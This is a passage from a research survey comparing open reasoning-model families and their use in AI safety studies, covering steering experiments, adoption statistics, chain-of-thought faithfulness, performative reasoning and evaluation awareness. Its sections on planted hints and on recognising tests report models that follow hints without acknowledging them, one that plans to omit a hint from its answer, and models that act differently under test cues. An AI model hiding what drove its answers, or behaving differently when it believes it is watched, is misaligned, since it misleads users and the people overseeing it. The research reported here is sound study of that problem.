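R1's distilled models also stayed useful because DeepSeek built each one on a model that anyone can download, so researchers can compare the network before and after it learned to imitate R1's reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to ask whether training gives a model new ways of reasoning or teaches it when to use those it already has.

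Their method builds a hybrid of the two models in each pair. They first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the reasoning model's chains of thought, which sorted them into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they then trained a steering vector in the base model. When the hybrid works on a problem, the base model writes the text and the reasoning model follows along. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the corresponding vector steers the base model. The score is the share of the gap that this closes:

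recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

High recovery suggests that the base model could already carry out the steps and needed only a signal for when to use them. The study's nine pairs cover four models distilled from R1, four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which had reinforcement learning without SFT, and QwQ-32B, which had both. Three of the nine started from Qwen2.5-32B, so they give the fairest comparison.

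| Model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Recovery on GSM8K | Recovery on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% |

In the Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, steering raised the base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. Venhoff and colleagues report that steering recovered an average of roughly 76% of the gap between base and trained models for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% for the four distilled ones. It recovered almost none of the gap for the two smallest distilled models.

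They tested whether the recovery depended on the vectors by changing parts of the method on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs. Recovery was about 77% with the unchanged method, 20% to 28% when they chose the category at random, and below zero when they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitation also changes those abilities. Their original abstract, from October 2025, covered only four reasoning models, reported recovery of up to 91%, and presented pretraining as the source of most reasoning mechanisms. With more pairs, that account holds up well only for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

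The result fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models usually pick up "wait" from other models' text rather than from reinforcement learning alone. Steering a base model towards its own style of reasoning is presumably easier than steering it towards R1's. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could also mean the method failed to find vectors that exist. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model to set the timing and strength of the steering at every disputed token, so it does not show that the base model could reason this well alone. All the reported tests are in mathematics.

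The study does not include Qwen3, gpt-oss or OLMo 3. Its method could not work on gpt-oss, which has no released base model. With OLMo 3, a researcher could compare imitation with reinforcement learning from one starting point, without relying on models from different developers, because Ai2 released a base model, a checkpoint after SFT and an RL-Zero version, all at 7 billion parameters. However, Ai2 included reasoning traces in the base model's training, so that model has already learned some of what the comparison is meant to detect. Llama 3.1 8B came out before R1 and cannot have learned from its text, so Llama and its R1-distilled version still have an advantage for isolating what imitation adds.

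In other work, the choice of R1 looks more like habit. *Aletheia* (2026) studies how to train models that judge whether code is correct. It runs its main experiments on Qwen models distilled from R1, then repeats them on OLMo 3 7B as a check. The same training recipe worked best in both families, and training the judge to reason first made the largest difference. But OLMo 3 did much better than the distilled model of the same size and about as well as the one with 14 billion parameters. It also came with its training data, and nothing in the research question required R1.

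## Comparing the families: how much they are used and whether findings carry over

By the end of 2025, safety researchers could choose from six families of open reasoning models. Researchers can read the full chain of thought in all six, but the families differ in nearly everything else that determines which experiments are possible.

| Family | Parameters | Can reasoning be turned off? | Is the model from before reasoning training public? | Checkpoints from training | Training data | Did a reward depend on the chain of thought? | Licence |
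|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion; distilled models 1.5 to 70 billion | No | Yes | None | Private | Yes, for safety and language | MIT |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 235 billion | Yes | Smaller models only | None | Private | Not disclosed | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama Nemotron | 8, 49 and 253 billion | Yes | Yes (Llama) | None | Post-training only | Not disclosed for chat | NVIDIA Open Model License |
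| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | No | Yes (Phi-4) | One after imitation, one after reinforcement learning | Private | Yes, for length, repetition and format | MIT |
| gpt-oss | 21 and 117 billion | No, but effort is adjustable | No | None | Private | OpenAI says not directly | Apache 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7 and 32 billion | No | Yes | Every stage | Public | Training code is open to inspection | Apache 2.0 |

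No family offers both public pretraining data and a way to turn reasoning on and off, so nobody can measure what reasoning changes in a model and also search that model's training text for the cause.

### How large was the move?

Downloads are the easiest measure of use to obtain. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. The table gives its download totals for some of the reasoning models as of 23 May 2026.

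| Model | Released | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 24.7 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 8.8 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 108 million |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 34.1 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 68.3 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 37.8 million |

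R1 was still the most downloaded model with more than 250 billion parameters, but the smaller gpt-oss-120b had overtaken it within ten months of release. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's two models were downloaded about as often each month as DeepSeek's whole range, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. OLMo is downloaded much less. All of Ai2's models together had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026.

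Small models nearly always get more downloads than large ones, so Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of similar size and age:

relative adoption = model's downloads t days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3, one of the highest results for any recent large model, but it had little competition. The next most popular model in its class, an older one from Mistral, had 6.1 million downloads in May.

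Derivatives, which are models fine-tuned or otherwise adapted from another model, are better evidence of active work. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on a Qwen model and 11% on a Meta model. These figures, from Lambert and Brand, include only derivatives with more than five downloads whose uploader named the parent model.

These figures don't measure how much researchers use each model. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, so bots and automated software tests inflate the totals, particularly for small models. A laboratory that downloads Qwen3-32B once and runs it for a year adds only one download, and researchers who rent a hosted model add none. Young sent all 41,832 queries in *Lie to Me* through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hosted models, so one of the broadest safety comparisons of these families would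 not appear in the download counts.

Counting the models researchers report using is a better approach. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. The classifier that identified use was right 89% of the time in testing. The table covers January to June 2026 and separates papers that used a single model family from those that used several.

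| Family | Share of 16,125 single-family papers | Share of 29,000 multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

In the two groups combined, Qwen models appear in 48% of the papers, DeepSeek models in 18% and gpt-oss models in 4%. The gpt-oss models had matched DeepSeek's in monthly downloads, but only about a quarter as many papers used them.

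In a second count, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract every model used in 74,029 computational linguistics papers published since 2018. Of the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight language model, 15,126 used one of Meta's, 8,788 a Qwen model and 3,815 one of DeepSeek's. Llama leads partly because the count includes years when it had few rivals. The ratio of Qwen to DeepSeek papers is 2.3, close to the 2.7 in Dunivin's figures, although the two studies used different papers and methods. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44% of the uses with a known size, so R1's large size was a handicap.

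Neither set of figures separates R1 from DeepSeek's ordinary models, or Qwen3 from Qwen2.5. The figures also reflect who writes the papers. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers in 2026 with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Researchers outside China also use Qwen. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), WIRED counted more than 60 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which American authors relied on it.

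The only source on the timing of the move is rougher. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) uses an automated tally of model names in the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers. DeepSeek's share was 0.21% in the last quarter of 2024, peaked at 1.89% in the second quarter of 2025 and was about 1.1% in early 2026. Qwen's share had reached 1.52% by the second quarter of 2026, and OLMo's was 0.18% that summer. Nobody checked the tally, and a paper can mention a model without using it, but the rise and partial fall in DeepSeek's share fit the release dates.

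### Which models safety studies chose

There appears to be no census of safety papers, but the models used in individual studies give some indication of how much each family is used, though a few studies that attracted attention are not a representative sample. In January 2025, Chua and Evans could test R1, its distilled models and an early version of QwQ-32B. By May, Abdelnabi and Salem were using Qwen3-32B alongside QwQ and a distilled model. Young's list from March 2026 has twelve models from nine developers, including gpt-oss-120b and two OLMo models. It still includes R1, but as a baseline for repeating Anthropic's earlier test.

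R1 can serve as a baseline because its weights remain available, whereas closed models often don't last as long. Dong and colleagues found that 34% of the papers using a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic used at least one that its developer has since shut down.

By 2026 researchers were moving from Qwen3 to newer models. Young tested Qwen3.5-27B, along with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, MiniMax-M2.5 and Step-3.5-Flash from the Chinese company StepFun. Aranguri worked mainly on Kimi K2.5, Donnelly and colleagues on Qwen3.5, and Heidari and colleagues included Google's Gemma 4. A result from R1 or Qwen3 is therefore useful to later researchers only if it also holds for models not tested in the original study.

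### Planted hints in twelve models

Young's study is the widest test of whether faithfulness results carry over. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints were:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation
- a reordering that always put the hinted answer first
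- an answer key in a block of metadata
- a statement of what the automated grader expected
- an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission

Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second used a program to search for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three other models.

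A companion paper by Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, uses the same responses to check whether a model that mentions the hint in its reasoning also mentions it in its answer. It searches both texts for keywords. The last column of the table gives the share of hint-following responses that had a keyword in the reasoning but not in the answer.

| Model | Faithful, by Claude's judgement | Faithful, by phrase search and panel | Hint in reasoning only |
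|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B (Baidu) | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
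| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

The models span 50 percentage points by Claude's judgement, so a figure for R1 is a poor guide to what another model will do. The ranking of the models changes between the two methods, although Young states that it is stable. Qwen3.5 is seventh by one method and first by the other, OLMo 3.1 drops from third to ninth, and the rank correlation between the methods is only about 0.67. The larger OLMo model is 24 points ahead of the smaller one by Claude's judgement but 8 points behind it by the phrase search.

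The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. The phrase search counts 97% of those responses as faithful and Claude counts 54%, probably because a model can mention the professor and still present its choice as the result of its own analysis. Young concludes that models admit to breaking rules more readily than to giving in to social pressure. Only Claude's judgements support this, because by the phrase search, models acknowledge the professor hint more often than any other.

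One pattern that seems to hold more widely is that models rarely admit to following an answer because they supposedly gave it before. Among the five hints that added text, this one had the lowest acknowledgement rate by Claude's judgement (35.5%) and the second lowest by the phrase search. Claude put the rate for gpt-oss-120b at 16.7%. Chua and Evans had found something similar in R1, which acknowledged an answer inserted as its own in 6% of cases.

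The averages also depend on how often each model followed each type of hint. Suppose two models both acknowledge grader hints 80% of the time and the earlier-conversation hint 40% of the time. If the first switches its answer 90 times because of the grader and 10 times because of the earlier conversation, its faithfulness rate is 76%. If the second switches 50 times for each, its rate is 60%. A similar difference in the mix of hints probably affects the comparison between gpt-oss and R1. By the companion paper's counts, about half of gpt-oss-120b's 819 hint-following answers came from grader hints and 9% from the professor's opinion. The professor's opinion accounted for 27% of R1's hint-following answers. By Claude's judgement, models acknowledge the grader far more often than the professor, so part of gpt-oss's 10-point lead may come from the mix of hints.

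### Mentioning the hint in the reasoning but not the answer

Across the twelve models, 55.4% of the hint-following responses had a keyword in the reasoning but not in the answer, 32.4% had one in both, 11.8% had one in neither, and 0.5% had one only in the answer. The share with a keyword only in the reasoning ranges from 19.6% for Qwen3.5 to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and DeepSeek's two models are near opposite ends of that range.

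Some of this variation comes from answer style. When gpt-oss-120b followed a hint about the grader, its answer was nearly always a single letter. That was reasonable because the prompt asked it to select one answer, but it left no room to mention the hint. R1 usually explains its answers, which gives it more chances to mention the hint and also to mislead. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, R1's reasoning supported option B, but its answer defended the hinted option D with an explanation about diluted urine that had not appeared in the reasoning. One gpt-oss chain of thought included a plan not to call the hinted option false in the answer, to avoid confusing the user. That is closer to deliberate omission, but a handful of transcripts cannot show how common it is.

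The keyword search may miscount acknowledgements. Its list includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning but not in a one-letter answer. The model also reached its length limit in about 6.5% of cases, which may have cut off an acknowledgement.

### When has the model settled on its answer?

*Reasoning Theater* avoids the question of what a model admits. It asks how early in the chain of thought the final answer can be read from the model's internals, and whether the text reveals it at the same point. Researchers at Goodfire and Harvard mainly used R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and tried three ways of predicting the model's final choice from a partial chain:

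- An attention probe read the hidden states.
- A prompt interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer if the model appeared to have committed to one.

On easy questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while Gemini reached similar accuracy only later. The researchers call this reasoning performative because the model writes as if it were still deciding. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in its answer had been above 90% since before the first word.

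To compare models, they measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and took the difference:

performativity = | rate at which the probe's accuracy rises − rate at which the monitor's accuracy rises |

If the probe rises from 85% to 95% while the monitor rises from 40% to 95%, most of the text reveals a decision the model had already made. If both rise together from 30%, the model is probably working out the answer as it writes.

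| Model | Easy questions (MMLU-Redux) | Hard questions (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1 and gpt-oss both reason more performatively on easy questions, and to about the same degree. This is one of the better examples of a finding that carries over, since the two models come from different developers and differ nearly sixfold in size. On hard questions, R1's score falls almost to zero, while gpt-oss's only halves. The reasoning chains from gpt-oss have far fewer steps, which makes its estimate noisier, so the measured gap may be larger than the real one.

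Finer details did not carry over. On the easy questions, R1's remarks that it was reconsidering tended to come shortly after the probe's prediction shifted. In gpt-oss they tended to come before the shift, as if writing them had caused it. The researchers do not rely on either pattern, because both changed with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted.

They also tested four of R1's distilled models on the easy questions. The larger the model, the more accurately the probe could read its answer at the start of its reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was smaller for small models, most likely because they found the questions harder and needed the reasoning. A small distilled model can therefore look more honest than R1 on this test even if both report their conclusions equally openly.

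### Recognising a test in 37 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., June 2026) presents the largest comparison of evaluation awareness in open models. It covers 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen2, Qwen3, Phi-4 and distilled R1 families, but does not include gpt-oss or OLMo.

In the first experiment, each model read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether each one came from an evaluation or ordinary use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The table shows some of the scores (chance is 0.5).

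| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.682 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.624 |
| Human annotators | 0.819 |

At similar sizes, the families' scores for recognising tests are within a few hundredths of each other. Training to follow instructions made more difference, raising scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07. Turning Qwen3's reasoning on or off changed its score by less than 0.015. The ability to recognise a test, at least in this form, therefore seems not to depend on reasoning training, although researchers usually study awareness by reading chains of thought.

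Most of the models' apparent ability to tell tests from real requests may be recognition of a format. Nayan and colleagues repeated the experiment on prompts that separated style from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.675 to 0.459. The best score on these prompts was 0.622, from a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters. This weakness carries over between families. Donnelly and colleagues had similarly found that their Qwen3.5 model's marker of awareness mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam.

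Another experiment tested whether such cues change behaviour. The researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, sometimes adding that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. They scored each response twice, once by keyword search and once with a language model as judge.

| Wording | Compliance, keyword search | Compliance, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 17.9% | 18.0% |
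| "This is a real situation" | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 17.4% | 13.2% |

The keyword search found a significant change in only one of 140 combinations of model and wording, while the model judge found 21. The averages also hide large differences. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B but hardly changed the average. Telling the models about a grader made them more cautious, but so did telling them that the situation was real, so caution alone does not show that a model thinks it is being tested.

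Nayan and colleagues then checked whether models that score high on one measure of awareness also score high on the others. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures correlated significantly. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was reworded (correlation −0.79). Calling one family more "evaluation-aware" than another therefore means little without naming the measure. Researchers may disagree about whether stated awareness affects behaviour partly because they have used different measures on different models.

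### What a difference between families can show

Comparisons like these can show that a finding is not peculiar to one model, but they are much worse at explaining why models differ. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the conclusions an experiment supports often depend on facts about the model that only some developers disclose. Young, for example, concludes that a model's family and training method predict faithfulness better than its size does. Size does explain little of the variation (R² of 0.07), but only three of the nine developers have two models on the list, and the two models in each pair differ by 12 to 24 points when Claude judges faithfulness. The twelve models vary in size, architecture, training text and rewards all at once, so nobody can tell which of these matters.

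Agreement between families can also mislead, because many of them are related. Nemotron and OLMo 3, for example, were both trained on text generated by R1, so a habit all three share may have come from R1. If a result holds for both R1 and gpt-oss, that is stronger evidence that it carries over than if it holds for R1, Nemotron and OLMo 3. However, nobody can rule out a connection between R1 and gpt-oss without gpt-oss's training data.

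Differences in ability are another likely source of confusion that researchers can address. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests how far a model's answer depends on its written steps. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing out the arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the correct arrangement is B, A, C, D and the altered step reads C, A, B, D, a model that relies on its text will apply the remaining swaps to the wrong arrangement. A program can score the answers without a judge model, because it can compute where each arrangement should lead.

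The study covers 25 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The families look very different when compared at the same model size, but much less so when compared at the same level of task performance.

| Model | Correct up to the altered step, when left alone | Answer followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 73% |
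| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% |

Across all 25 models, ability and reliance on the text correlated at 0.99. Some of that correlation is inevitable, since a model that cannot track the boxes also cannot follow an altered step. But among the capable models, reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only the problems they had handled correctly before the alteration. Base and fully trained versions of Qwen3 hardly differed at 4 billion parameters and above.

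The same explanation could account for part of the gaps elsewhere. In Young's study, accuracy without hints ranged from 67.7% for OLMo 3 7B to 90.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and *Reasoning Theater* found that weaker models needed more of their reasoning to reach an answer. Comparing families only on questions that are about equally hard for every model would remove some of this difference. But Xin's result does not directly test the reasoning models, because the study did not include R1, gpt-oss or OLMo 3 Think, and it ran Qwen3 with reasoning switched off. The largest model also had only 14 billion parameters, and each written step was a single line in a fixed format.
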